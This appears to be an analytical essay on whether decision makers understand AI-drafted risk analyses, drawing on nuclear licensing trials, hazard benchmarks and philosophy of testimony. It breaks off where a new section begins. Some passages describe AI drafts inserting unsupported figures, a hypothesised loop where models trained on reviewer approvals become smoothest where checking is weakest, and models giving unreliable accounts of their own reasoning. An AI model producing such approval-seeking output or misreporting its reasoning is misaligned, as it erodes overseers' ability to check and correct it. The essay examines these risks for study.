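# When AI Systems Write the Risk Analysis: Do Human Decision Makers Still Understand It?

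## What it means to understand a risk analysis, and where AI now writes them

A risk analysis is a reasoned account of what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what someone is doing about it. Nuclear operators, carmakers, medical device firms and governments all rely on them, and in several of these fields a law or technical standard requires one before something dangerous may go ahead. Until recently people wrote them, but since about 2023 engineers have been trying out large language models, AI systems that generate text from instructions, for drafting them. By 2026 such systems were producing whole chapters of reactor safety documents in a day. People still review, sign and act on these chapters, but it is less clear that they understand them well enough to question, change and answer for them.

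### The documents and the people

Hazard analysis is the part of risk analysis that looks for ways a system can cause harm. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a chemical plant's drawing pipe by pipe and records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation, such as no flow or too much pressure. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts with the outcome instead. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe how it moves from losses to the hazards that lead to them, then to unsafe control actions, and then to the constraints that prevent those actions. For a drug pump, the loss might be a patient's death, the hazard an overdose, the unsafe control action running the motor after the set dose has been delivered, and the constraint a rule that the motor must stop at that dose.

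A safety case is broader. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and hazard analyses supply part of the evidence. British nuclear regulators treat it as a way to show understanding. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?*, argues from this that someone who regards the safety case report as merely an artefact will automate it differently from someone who thinks its purpose is understanding.

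Every risk analysis involves three roles. The author does the analysis and writes it down, the reviewer checks it, and the decision maker accepts the risk and acts on it, as when a regulator grants a licence or an executive starts a plant. In a small firm one person may hold two of these roles, but they are still different jobs. AI has taken on more of the author's work than of the reviewer's or the decision maker's.

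### Two leak detectors

Suppose a plant has two gas-leak detectors, and each misses 1 leak in 100 because of a fault in that detector. In the risk analysis, the chance that both miss the same leak is 1 in 10,000, which is 1/100 × 1/100. This is correct if the failures are independent, meaning that a fault in one detector does not make a fault in the other more likely.

Now suppose both detectors draw on one power supply, which is down 1 time in 200. Both fail whenever the supply fails, and in the remaining 199 cases out of 200 they can still fail separately:

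1/200 + (199/200 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.0051

That is about 1 time in 196, or about 51 times the rate given in the report. The headline number doesn't show this, so a manager could repeat it correctly to the board without knowing that a wiring diagram might show it to be badly wrong.

| Arrangement | Chance that every detector fails |
|---|---|
| Two detectors, independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two detectors, one shared supply | about 1 in 196 |
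| Three detectors, one shared supply | about 1 in 200 |
| Two detectors, each with its own supply | about 1 in 4,470 |

Understanding a risk analysis means being able to say why its conclusion holds, which assumptions it depends on and what would change it. The detectors use four tests based on this definition.

1. State the reasons. Why 1 in 10,000? Because the analysis multiplied two failure rates, which is legitimate only for independent failures.
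2. Name the assumptions that carry the result. Independence carries nearly all of it here. Other assumptions matter much less: if the 1 in 100 already includes power cuts, the answer with a shared supply moves only from 1 in 196 to 1 in 199.
3. Predict what a change would do. A third detector on the same supply sounds like a sensible precaution and buys almost nothing. Separate supplies cut the risk more than twentyfold.
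4. Say what evidence would overturn it. The wiring diagram would. So would a maintenance log in which both detectors went dead together twice in 500 tests, when independence predicts one such event in 10,000.

A person could pass all four without having written a word of the analysis. An author who copied last year's report could fail them.

Understanding is also easy to confuse with ownership and accountability. People feel ownership of an analysis when they regard it as their own and are ready to defend and revise it, and they can feel this even about work they have misunderstood. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The plant manager who signs has this duty whether or not they understood the point about the power supply.

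Good results do not guarantee understanding either. Suppose an AI system spots the shared supply, reports 1 in 196 and recommends a second supply, and the manager orders one. The document and the decision are both better, but the manager may still be unable to say why the second supply was worth buying. If so, the manager will be no better prepared to judge a contractor's proposal next year to merge the two supplies to save money.

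Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself, is the best-known way for this to go wrong. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice from a machine, for example when the analysis recommends a third detector on the same power supply and the manager buys it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine's output leaves it out, as when the analysis doesn't cover the power supply and nobody asks about it. Omission errors are harder for a reviewer to catch because the analysis contains no sentence to disagree with.

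### An AI-written licensing chapter

AI-written analysis now appears in intelligence work, where a false report about a Chinese ship has already caused alarm, and in AI developers' reports on the risks of their own models. Nuclear licensing shows in unusual detail how the drafting works. A company that wants to run a commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Department of Energy authorises demonstration reactors separately, using safety documents in a different form. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool made by Everstar, had converted safety documents from one form to the other. Gordian generated 208 pages in a day, work that the Department said usually takes a team four to six weeks.

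The AI worked largely from analysis that people had already done. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the team supplied three safety analyses written by human experts: a preliminary one for a generic gas-cooled reactor, one for the Idaho site and one for a microreactor test facility. It also supplied federal regulations and the NRC's document archive. Experts wrote "skill modules", instructions that fixed what each section had to contain, tied it to the regulations and required citations. The AI then produced chapter 5 of a licence application. The day's work was therefore closer to translation than to a fresh search for hazards, and the comparison with four to six weeks leaves out the time experts spent writing the modules and reviewing the result.

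One expert then checked the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, and judged it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first issue of a controlled engineering document, which reviewers then comment on and correct. The judgment is favorable for a machine draft, but it falls well short of a finding that the chapter was ready to submit.

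One known fault is that the tool did not reliably separate a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. The operating range is where the plant normally runs, and the safety limit is the value it must not cross, so anyone who confuses the two loses sight of the margin between them. A Department spokesperson told Nuclear News about this weakness, but the Department's own announcement does not mention it and describes Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred". Neither account gives the number of errors or the hours the expert spent on the 208 pages, so it is hard to judge how thorough the review was.

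The spokesperson also said that the Department intends to use AI to write drafts and to shift experts' work to refining and reviewing them. This is serial review, in which the AI writes the analysis first and people then check it. The alternative is human-first work, in which people finish their own analysis before they see the AI's.

Idaho National Laboratory, a partner in the demonstration, had published a franker account of an earlier trial. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to draft the opening chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis, which sets out the safety basis of a Department facility as designed, before a fuller analysis covers it as built. The chapter covered a hypothetical reactor inside a real test dome for reactors of up to 20 megawatts thermal. Nuclear safety analysts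 found that the draft included emergency core cooling and boric acid control, neither of which this reactor relies on, and a power rating of 600 megawatts. It also contained leftover instructions to the model and stretches of conversation between the tool's AI agents. In a separate check of one section, the team found a containment leakage limit of 10,500 cubic centimetres per second. The design document gives 5,500, and no source contained the higher figure.

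The analysts nonetheless estimated that such a draft would halve the time needed to produce the document. This was their judgement as experienced readers, and nobody timed the work.

Much of this is already out of date, because the tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. When the team gave the same section to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both stated the leak rate correctly and scored 5 out of 5 for factual correctness, compared with 2 for the GPT-4o tool. But GPT-5.2's text did not mention the reactor protection system, the equipment that shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The reviewer had to know that a reactor has such a system to notice the omission, because checking every number in the text would not have revealed it.

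The team found something similar when it changed the tool's settings. In these systems, software picks passages from the source documents and gives them to the model. When the team set a low threshold for how relevant a passage must be, the draft included decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, which are plausible for a nuclear site but had no clear support in the documents for this one. A reader cannot tell such a paragraph from a well-founded one without checking the sources.

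Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, also from the Idaho laboratory, built a system to make such weaknesses visible, described in *From Data to Evidence*. The model had to cite a passage for every factual claim and insert a marker wherever evidence for a required topic was missing. The researchers used the system to draft the safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. It processed 53 sections in about 90 minutes and left 201 markers across 28 of the 47 sections that the model wrote. The researchers found four critical factual errors. One section said the reactor used highly enriched uranium instead of low-enriched uranium, because the software had retrieved general guidance for other reactors. After the researchers tightened the instructions and redrafted nine sections, they found no remaining unsupported claims.

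Mandelli and his co-authors distinguish commission risk, an unsupported claim in the submitted report, from omission risk, a required topic that is absent from it. These faults in the draft become commission and omission errors, in the sense used above, only when a person accepts the draft without correcting them. The markers help by showing a reviewer where evidence is missing, whereas a human author might have written around the same gaps. Citations are of limited help. In the detector example, both failure rates could be properly cited while the assumption of independence had no citation, because nobody had written it down as a claim. Citations let a reader trace a number to its source, but that does not meet the second test of understanding.

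### AI on the regulator's side

The NRC is also under pressure to go faster. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed it to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for licensing decisions. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a set of slides from Argonne National Laboratory, lists seven years and $500 million for the NuScale reactor around 2020, and a goal of a year and a half and $10 million.

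In August 2025 the NRC launched SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and answers from the agency's own documents. Most of the agency's other AI uses were still pilots in March 2026, its chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026). By June Sall was saying that AI had shortened licensing reviews, by months according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). The agency's stated policy is that AI does not substitute for professional judgment (NRC, *How We Are Using AI*).

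Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* shows most clearly how this works for a reviewer. A power uprate is permission for an existing plant to run at higher power, and a review covers about 120 technical areas across 17 branches of the agency. Staff use SimplifAI to summarise the application, compare it with precedents and check it against questions the agency asked earlier applicants. One sample prompt is an instruction to sort each numbered section of an application into one of three bins, using the agency's guidance on how much review a topic deserves, and to explain each choice.

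The sorting may matter more than Nakanishi, a branch chief, suggests by classing it among routine, administrative tasks. People pay less attention to a section marked for light review. If that section contains the shared power supply, reviewers could miss it without anyone making a bad judgement. The tool's explanations give staff something to check, provided that they check the sections marked for light review as well as the ones picked out for closer review.

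AI may therefore be used on both sides of a review. The Department of Energy also plans a "reviewing agent" that will evaluate AI-generated documents against NRC guidance before anyone submits them. AI models could then draft, check and sort a passage before a person reads it closely. This is still only a prospect, since the 208-page chapter described a generic reactor that nobody was applying to build. But FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC among the collaborators on that demonstration, so the regulator has seen the method from the applicant's side.

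The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes more likely, and that licensing exists to make operators demonstrate control over their risks and take responsibility for them. The first objection weakens as models improve, but the second doesn't depend on accuracy, because an operator could submit a flawless chapter and still be unable to explain it.

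### How accurate the drafts are

The newest broad measurement comes from the car industry. Under the standard ISO 26262, engineers take a malfunction and a driving situation and rate how severe the harm would be, how often cars are in that situation, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a risk class. The lowest class, QM, requires ordinary quality management, and classes A to D require increasingly strict safety measures.

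*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 such cases from industrial projects, all concerning a car that accelerates or applies torque when it should not. Certified engineers had done the original analyses. The researchers then ran nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of the cases, with three worked examples in each prompt.

The models named the people at risk almost perfectly but were poor at assigning the risk class. The best macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, was 0.261. GPT-5.5 achieved it and put 41.5% of cases in the right class. A crude set of hand-written rules (if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, assume the worst severity) scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The models had the most trouble judging whether people could avoid the harm. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33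 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing. The engineers rated the situation easy to control and assigned class B. The model rated it nearly uncontrollable, and that rating alone raised the class to D.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the classification worse. The share of class A, B and C cases that they put in QM, where no special safety measures apply, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. A reviewer would have received fuller explanations for classifications that more often wrongly ruled out special safety measures.

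Wu and colleagues conclude that models write plausible hazard descriptions but fail at rating the hazards. But the descriptions also scored poorly. No model got above 0.2 out of 1 for capturing the causal chain of the event and its setting, and typical descriptions left out the bend in the road or the slippery surface. The evidence is limited, though, because SAFARI covers one malfunction and the models worked without a company's internal documents. Newer models have also appeared since, so the exact scores may already be out of date.

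Other fields lack a benchmark of this size. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found recurring complaints about missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, hidden assumptions and weak countermeasures. They also distrust much of the testing, because public case studies may have been in the models' training data and common text metrics do not measure whether a safety claim is correct. Tetteh and colleagues describe other faults that a busy reader could easily miss, such as a citation to a nonexistent standard or a constraint too vague to test. There is less doubt about speed. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, but there are few industrial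 reference studies to check those rows against.

Results from older models may not apply to current ones. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini. Bloomfield asked models from the same two families for doubts about a safety argument. Their long lists included the right general type of doubt but missed the specific one he considered most important. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Graydon and Lehman concluded in 2025 that engineers should treat AI-generated safety arguments as experimental until further research proved them valid.

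One of these older results is relevant to reviewing the work of newer models too. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models of the GPT-4o generation the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's version, but only 19 to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. A reviewer who judged the worksheets by their similarity to an expert's would have accepted all four, even though their scenarios were mostly invalid.

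## Three views on what decision makers lose or gain

When a plant manager accepts a hazard worksheet because it looks like an expert's, but most of its accident scenarios are invalid, people disagree about what went wrong. Some say the manager, or someone the manager could ask, should have done the analysis instead of receiving it. Others say managers never read such worksheets closely when engineers wrote them, and that a manager who can question the software about any row is better off than before. A third group thinks the plant lacked a reliable check, and that the manager's understanding of the worksheet is the wrong thing to worry about.

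The three views are the authorship view, the information view and the checking view. Few writers hold only one, and some of the best material for each view comes from people who would reject part of it.

### The authorship view

The classic argument that people who hand over work lose their understanding of it comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. Both jobs require a good knowledge of the plant, but operators had gained that knowledge by running the plant themselves, which they no longer did.

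Bainbridge argued that the knowledge fades because people recall efficiently only what they use often, and because they build it up only by acting on it and seeing whether it works. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because trainees without practical experience have nothing to relate the theory to. The first people to supervise an automated plant could manage because they had once controlled it by hand, but their successors would lack those skills. If the same holds for AI drafting, the harm will arrive late. An experienced engineer may review AI drafts very well in 2026, but that would be weak evidence that an engineer who starts in 2030 and has only ever reviewed drafts could do the same.

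A firm installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear by what standard a human should accept or reject the computer's. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer could similarly initial every page of a safety document without taking in what it says.

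Bainbridge's point about checking applies less well to documents because it rests partly on speed. A control computer makes decisions faster than anyone can follow, whereas a reviewer can take a month over a chapter. That advantage disappears if a tool produces 208 pages in a day and managers expect the review to keep pace. The argument about knowledge applies better. Someone who has only read finished analyses may know "common causes" only as a heading, whereas an engineer who has spent years working out how equipment fails knows to ask what two detectors have in common.

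Producing an analysis teaches more than reading one mainly because the author has to make the choices. To arrive at 1 in 10,000 for the two leak detectors, somebody has to decide to multiply the two failure rates, and making that decision can lead them to ask whether the failures are independent. A careless author may multiply out of habit and never ask. But a reader receives the number with the choice already made, and nothing about it shows where the analysis could have gone differently. In Edge's *Learning By Thinking*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo similarly says that people put so much effort into explaining things that have already happened because something about the process of explaining is crucial to predicting and intervening later. If the benefit lies in the process, a reader who receives the explanation ready-made may miss a good part of it.

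Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by asking what people can pass on by telling. They use "testimony" for any case of learning something from another person's word. Much of the debate is about moral testimony, for example whether it is all right to believe that an act is wrong just because someone trustworthy says so. One reason for unease, which Hills (2013) discusses in *Moral Testimony*, is that people should aim for moral understanding and use it to make their own judgements. The point also applies outside ethics. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The son now knows the cause, but he does not understand why the house burned down because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

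Applied to risk analysis, the argument goes like this:

1. A decision maker who reads someone else's analysis learns its conclusions by testimony.
2. Testimony can give the reader knowledge that a conclusion is true, and even knowledge of the stated reason.
3. Understanding also requires a grasp of how the reason supports the conclusion, and readers have to achieve this for themselves.
4. So a finished analysis, however good, does not by itself give its reader understanding.

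The argument depends mostly on its third step. Hills says this grasp involves being able to follow an explanation, give it in one's own words, and work out the right answer when the case changes a little. The last ability is the hardest to get from testimony. A manager who has read that a shared power supply makes two detectors fail together has learned something true and useful, but may still not know what to think about two detectors with separate supplies and the same maintenance contractor.

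The argument applies just as much to documents that people wrote, but a human author usually understood the analysis, so the manager could call them with questions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to the problem of an organisation in which nobody remaining understands the work well enough to oversee it. They argue that when people oversee AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one, "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes domain skill, critical judgement and an awareness of what the system is doing, and people maintain these by doing the kind of work they now give to the agent.

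Mitchell and her co-authors apply Bainbridge's argument to newer machines and add a feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of good performance, and may train on it. A tired reviewer tends to approve fluent summaries and plans that are easy to skim. A system trained on those approvals will produce more of the same, which makes the next reviewer even less attentive. Drafts of a safety document would then become smoothest in the parts that reviewers check least. This is possible, but the three have not shown that it is happening, and it depends on developers using approvals from this kind of work in training.

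The best objection to the authorship view is that people sometimes come to understand things by being told. In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd argues that this holds for anything easy to understand, and that what is easy depends on the person. His running example is a baseball pitcher who deliberately lets a strong hitter walk to first base. A listener who knows a little baseball understands why once told that the next batter is weaker. Likewise, a veteran instrument engineer who reads that both detectors share a power supply has nothing left to work out. Boyd thinks the opposite claim looks plausible only because philosophers tend to pick difficult examples.

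Holders of the authorship view can reply with a distinction from Hills's *Moral testimony* (2019). Transmission, where the listener takes the speaker's word, gives second-hand knowledge, while propagation, a different method of teaching, gives first-hand knowledge. On this account the engineer did do the work, but very quickly. Whether to call that testimony hardly matters for risk analysis, because both sides can agree that background knowledge lets a reader get understanding from a page. A more troubling reply combines Boyd and Bainbridge. If people acquire that background by doing analyses, then the readers who can learn from a finished analysis are those who used to write analyses themselves, and there will be fewer such readers every year.

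Mitchell and her co-authors also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for people's habits to catch up. The first point is weaker for risk analysis than for agents in general, because a draft safety chapter is a document for the user to evaluate.

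### The information view

Before AI, ministers and plant managers already used risk analyses that other people had written. They read a summary, asked a few questions at a meeting and relied on the people who had done the work. Willard, a scholar of argument, argued in *Authority* (1990) that public decision makers cannot avoid depending on expert testimony, and that demanding that individuals master complex fields is no solution. If he is right, the authorship view sets the wrong standard. A more useful standard is how much a busy official learned from a staff paper, which was often little.

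Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, worry a good deal about people handing their judgement to AI, but they accept that whether the result is better or worse depends on the baseline and the user. They grant that AI advice can make expertise available to people who lack it, improve poor decisions and suggest alternatives the user would not have considered.

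The most developed case for a gain comes from intelligence analysis. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* is by practitioners who are building an intelligence team around AI, so they have a stake in the method. They complain that an analyst considers several hypotheses, weighs the biases of sources and sketches contingencies, but then compresses all this into a finished paper of a few pages, which leaves out the rejected hypotheses and most of the weighing. The reader sees a conclusion, perhaps with a note on confidence, and cannot tell a close call from an easy one.

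Analysts compressed their work because nobody had time to record or read everything. The practitioners argue that AI removes this pressure, and they propose making the record itself the main product. While working, an analyst marks how reliable a source is, how credible an item is and how much weight the item should carry for a given question. The software immediately stores each judgement as structured data, links it to a lasting subject such as a person or company, and records where the item came from. Readers can then search or query the record and get the analyst's latest judgement without waiting for the next scheduled paper.

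The leak detector example shows what a decision maker could gain from this. Suppose the engineer considered a shared power supply and dismissed it because an old drawing showed two supplies. A finished report would give only the figure "1 in 10,000". The record keeps the dismissed possibility and the drawing's date, so a manager who knows about last year's rewiring could spot the problem without knowing any probability theory. Managers can rarely contribute their own knowledge in this way when the document arrives finished.

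A record like this also allows different versions for different readers. A finance director, a lawyer and a shipping manager face different risks from the same crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, so a single report suits none of them very well. Tailored reports, such as the US President's Daily Brief, have been so expensive that few people other than heads of government get them. The practitioners think AI can tailor reports for hundreds or thousands of readers while keeping the underlying analysis the same.

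The practitioners also want to check forecasts against outcomes. If the record preserves each forecast as the analyst made it, someone can compare it with what happened, for instance with a Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An analyst who gives an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a lower average is better. The practitioners write that recording judgements makes it possible to measure accuracy and trace an error to the weighting that caused it, but doesn't make analysts more accurate. They also admit that they do not yet have a long track record.

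Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, reaches a similar conclusion from the customer's side. *Agile Analysis* (Schlickenmaier, 2023) described how commercial satellite firms had led public discussion of Russia's preparations for invading Ukraine, work governments once did, and proposed borrowing start-up methods. *Software-Defined Intelligence* goes further, arguing that generative AI is increasing the pressure for radical change in how agencies meet customers' demands, and that without such change the American agencies risk becoming obsolete before they notice. Much of this concerns the survival of institutions, but it also bears on understanding, because a minister who cannot get a quick answer from the official analysts will get one elsewhere, probably from a source with no record to inspect.

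Being able to ask questions also weakens the argument from testimony. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd distinguishes testimony that a listener simply defers to from testimony that speaker and listener produce together, and argues that the second kind can give moral understanding. He is writing about conversations on ethics, but the idea extends naturally to a manager who asks an AI system what a third detector would do, learns that it would do almost nothing, asks why, and then tries separate supplies. The manager has then practised predicting the effect of a change, which is one of the tests of understanding. A staff paper doesn't offer this practice, and few managers would keep an engineer for an hour to get it.

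The most serious objection comes from the Cipher Brief practitioners themselves, who do not let AI make the judgements in their own system. A model can produce fluent reasons for a conclusion, but its account of its own reasoning is not a dependable record of why it reached that conclusion. If a manager asks what else an AI system considered when it wrote the analysis, the answer may be a list that the model has just composed. The list can still be useful, since a possibility is worth checking wherever it came from. But unlike the lost layer of a staff paper, it is not evidence that anyone weighed those possibilities and had grounds for rejecting them.

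Their reply is a division of labour in which software handles the volume, analysts make the judgements and the system records what they decided. This keeps the record accurate, but people still have to form every judgement, so much of the time that AI drafting was supposed to save goes back into the work. The result is human authorship with a far better archive, and Bainbridge would have little to object to. Someone who also wants the AI to write the analysis has to argue instead that many answers can be judged on their own merits. The calculation for a third detector, for example, is right or wrong regardless of how the model arrived at it. That argument is weaker for a judgement that some hazard is too remote to include.

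Another objection concerns the long-term effects of easy access on readers and analysts. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage seldom shows up as an immediate error. The Cipher Brief practitioners could answer that the old system also had bad incentives, such as pressure to fill a scheduled report in a quiet week. That is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A manager with instant answers may feel well informed, ask fewer questions over time, and never ask about the wiring.

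### The checking view

On the checking view, both arguments so far put too much weight on what one person understands. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by observing that he believes many things for which he has no evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. As Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Hardwig could imagine gathering the evidence for some of these beliefs, but the world is too large, and his time and intellect too limited, to do so for all of them. Hardwig does not conclude that he should give these beliefs up.

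The detectors illustrate his argument. An engineer has good reasons to think that both will fail 1 time in 196. The manager has good reasons to think that the engineer's belief is well founded, such as the engineer's training and past work, and colleagues who would object to a mistake. The manager therefore has good reason to believe the figure too, without having the engineer's reasons and perhaps without being able to follow them. Deferring can be more rational than thinking for oneself, because a manager who insisted on working it out alone would usually end up with a less well-founded belief.

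Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper on charmed particles with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for all of it. Willard adds that expert fields also depend on authority, especially when a claim crosses from one field to another. A reactor safety document draws on many fields, and the person who writes about cooling takes material properties from one specialist and earthquake data from another. If nobody ever held the whole analysis in mind, a decision maker who is required to do so must meet a standard that even its authors did not meet.

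Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence work in much the same terms in *AI and Expertise*, written in 2026 for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Martin calls intelligence a delegation by decision makers of "their senses and sense-making". A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot walk round an enemy's missiles. They lack the capacity to collect or interpret the information themselves, so they have other people do both. Interpretation has always been part of what they delegate. On this view, an official who relies on analysis that they could not have produced is using the service as intended.

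In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework in which handing work to an AI system also means transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clearly specified roles. They want delegation to adapt to changing circumstances and cope with unexpected failures, which they think existing methods do badly. This suggests that a manager who doesn't know why the risk is 1 in 196 would instead know who or what produced the figure, who is responsible for it and how anyone would find out if it were wrong.

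Hardwig's argument has a gap when the author is an AI system, because it requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has good reasons. It is doubtful that a language model has reasons in the relevant sense. Reliabilism offers a way around this problem. It holds that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). A large simulation has too many steps for anyone to follow, so nobody can justify trusting its output by checking the calculation step by step. Durán and Formanek instead base the justification on four things: tests that the program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements, tests of whether the result holds under different assumptions, the history of where such methods succeeded and failed, and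 expert judgement.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still cannot fully explain how lithium affects mood. They had good grounds for using both because patients got better, whereas medical theories have often been plausible but wrong. London therefore wants regulators to ask for evidence that a system is accurate in a particular use, and thinks that demanding an explanation could lead people to choose a less accurate system because its explanation is more convincing.

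The checking view is practical to apply at the plant. Before the manager signs, an engineer who has not seen the AI's draft lists everything the two detectors share. A technician then switches off each power supply in turn and watches what stops working. This test would reveal the shared supply in a few minutes, even if the manager has forgotten what independence means. A manager who understands probability perfectly but trusts the wiring diagram will get the wrong answer, which is a strong argument for checking if the main concern is gas leaks.

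It is hard to know whether the process is reliable. Doctors could count the patients who recovered after taking aspirin, but serious accidents are rare and each plant is different. Suppose the plant tests both detectors together once a month, and they share a power supply. If the chance of both failing in a given test is 1 in 196, there is still about a 54% chance that it won't happen in ten years of tests, so a clean record would hardly distinguish that risk from 1 in 10,000. Brier scores have the same problem. They work for forecasts that can be checked every week, but are little use for events that happen once in a century. AI models also change every few months, so evidence about one model may not apply to its successor.

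Durán and Formanek would reply that track record is only one of their four sources. Engineers can test parts of an analysis without waiting for a disaster, as the technician does with the power supplies. They can also test the reviewers. Mitchell and her co-authors, who want these measures in order to protect human judgement, suggest planting known errors in an AI system's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. This gives a figure within weeks, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It doesn't cover unfamiliar ones, which are a large part of what a risk analysis is for.

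Checks, like the detectors, have to be independent of one another, because a second reviewer who mostly trusts the first will catch few of the errors the first one missed. This is a reason to take seriously Dellsén's argument in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*. He accepts that inquiry is social, but argues that experts should still weigh the evidence for themselves instead of relying on each other's word. When experts defer to one another, their agreement gives an outsider much weaker evidence that they are right. For the same reason, using one AI model to check another may add little if the two share training data.

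Supporters of the checking view can accept all this, because they claim only that the *decision maker* need not understand the analysis. Reviewers can still understand it very well. But some people have to decide which checks are worth doing, notice when they have stopped working and recognise hazards that no checklist includes. If they learn to do this by writing analyses, then the checking view depends on the same supply of skill that supporters of the authorship view say is running out.

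Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno focus instead on how language models differ from human advisers. People who rely on a doctor or a lawyer hand over only part of the decision, can challenge the advice, and can complain if it is negligent. With a language model, they argue, people may hand over the whole decision, the reasoning is opaque, and nobody carries professional responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues in effect propose adding the missing safeguards when people delegate to AI. That may well work for roles and permissions, but it is less clear what it would mean to transfer accountability to software, since it has no professional licence that could be revoked.

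### The facts that would settle it

The three views are partly about different things. A searchable record could improve the document and an independent test could improve the decision while the manager understands less than before, and this would be consistent with all three views. Some people will also want those who run dangerous plants to understand the plants even if it makes no measurable difference to safety. The views conflict over whether a good document or a good check is enough, and that depends largely on five questions about how people and AI systems behave.

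| Question | Authorship view | Information view | Checking view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people learn as much from reading an analysis as from producing one? | No, except where they already have the background | Enough, if they can ask questions | It matters for reviewers, not for the decision maker |
| Do reviewers catch what an AI-written analysis gets wrong or leaves out? | Less and less, as their skills fade | More often, if they can see the reasoning and the rejected options | Yes, if the checks are independent and someone tests them |
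| Does relying on AI differ from relying on human staff? | Yes, because there may be no author who understands | Yes, mostly for the better, because AI is always available to answer | Not in principle, if its reliability is known |
| Who answers for the decision, and can they explain it? | The person who signs, who may be unable to | The person who signs, with a better record to draw on | Whoever the delegation makes responsible, by showing that the checks were sound |
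| Does a change in working method help? | Yes, if people do part of the analysis themselves | Yes, if analysts record their judgements as they go | Yes, if it adds a separate check |

Each of the three views would have trouble with some combination of answers. If readers learn little but reviewers still catch most errors, the authorship view is right about understanding but overstates the danger of losing it. If readers learn a great deal from questioning an AI system but miss what it leaves out, being well informed doesn't protect them much. And if reviewers catch errors only when they have done the analysis themselves first, the checking view still holds, but checking requires nearly all the human work that AI drafting was supposed to replace.

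## Whether reading a finished analysis gives the understanding that producing one does

The authorship view depends on people learning more from producing an analysis than from reading one. To test this properly, researchers have to compare people who did different amounts of the work and question them without the document. The experiment closest to a real risk analysis makes that comparison but doesn't question people without the document. Most of the experiments that do both are about computer code.

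### Preparing for a negotiation

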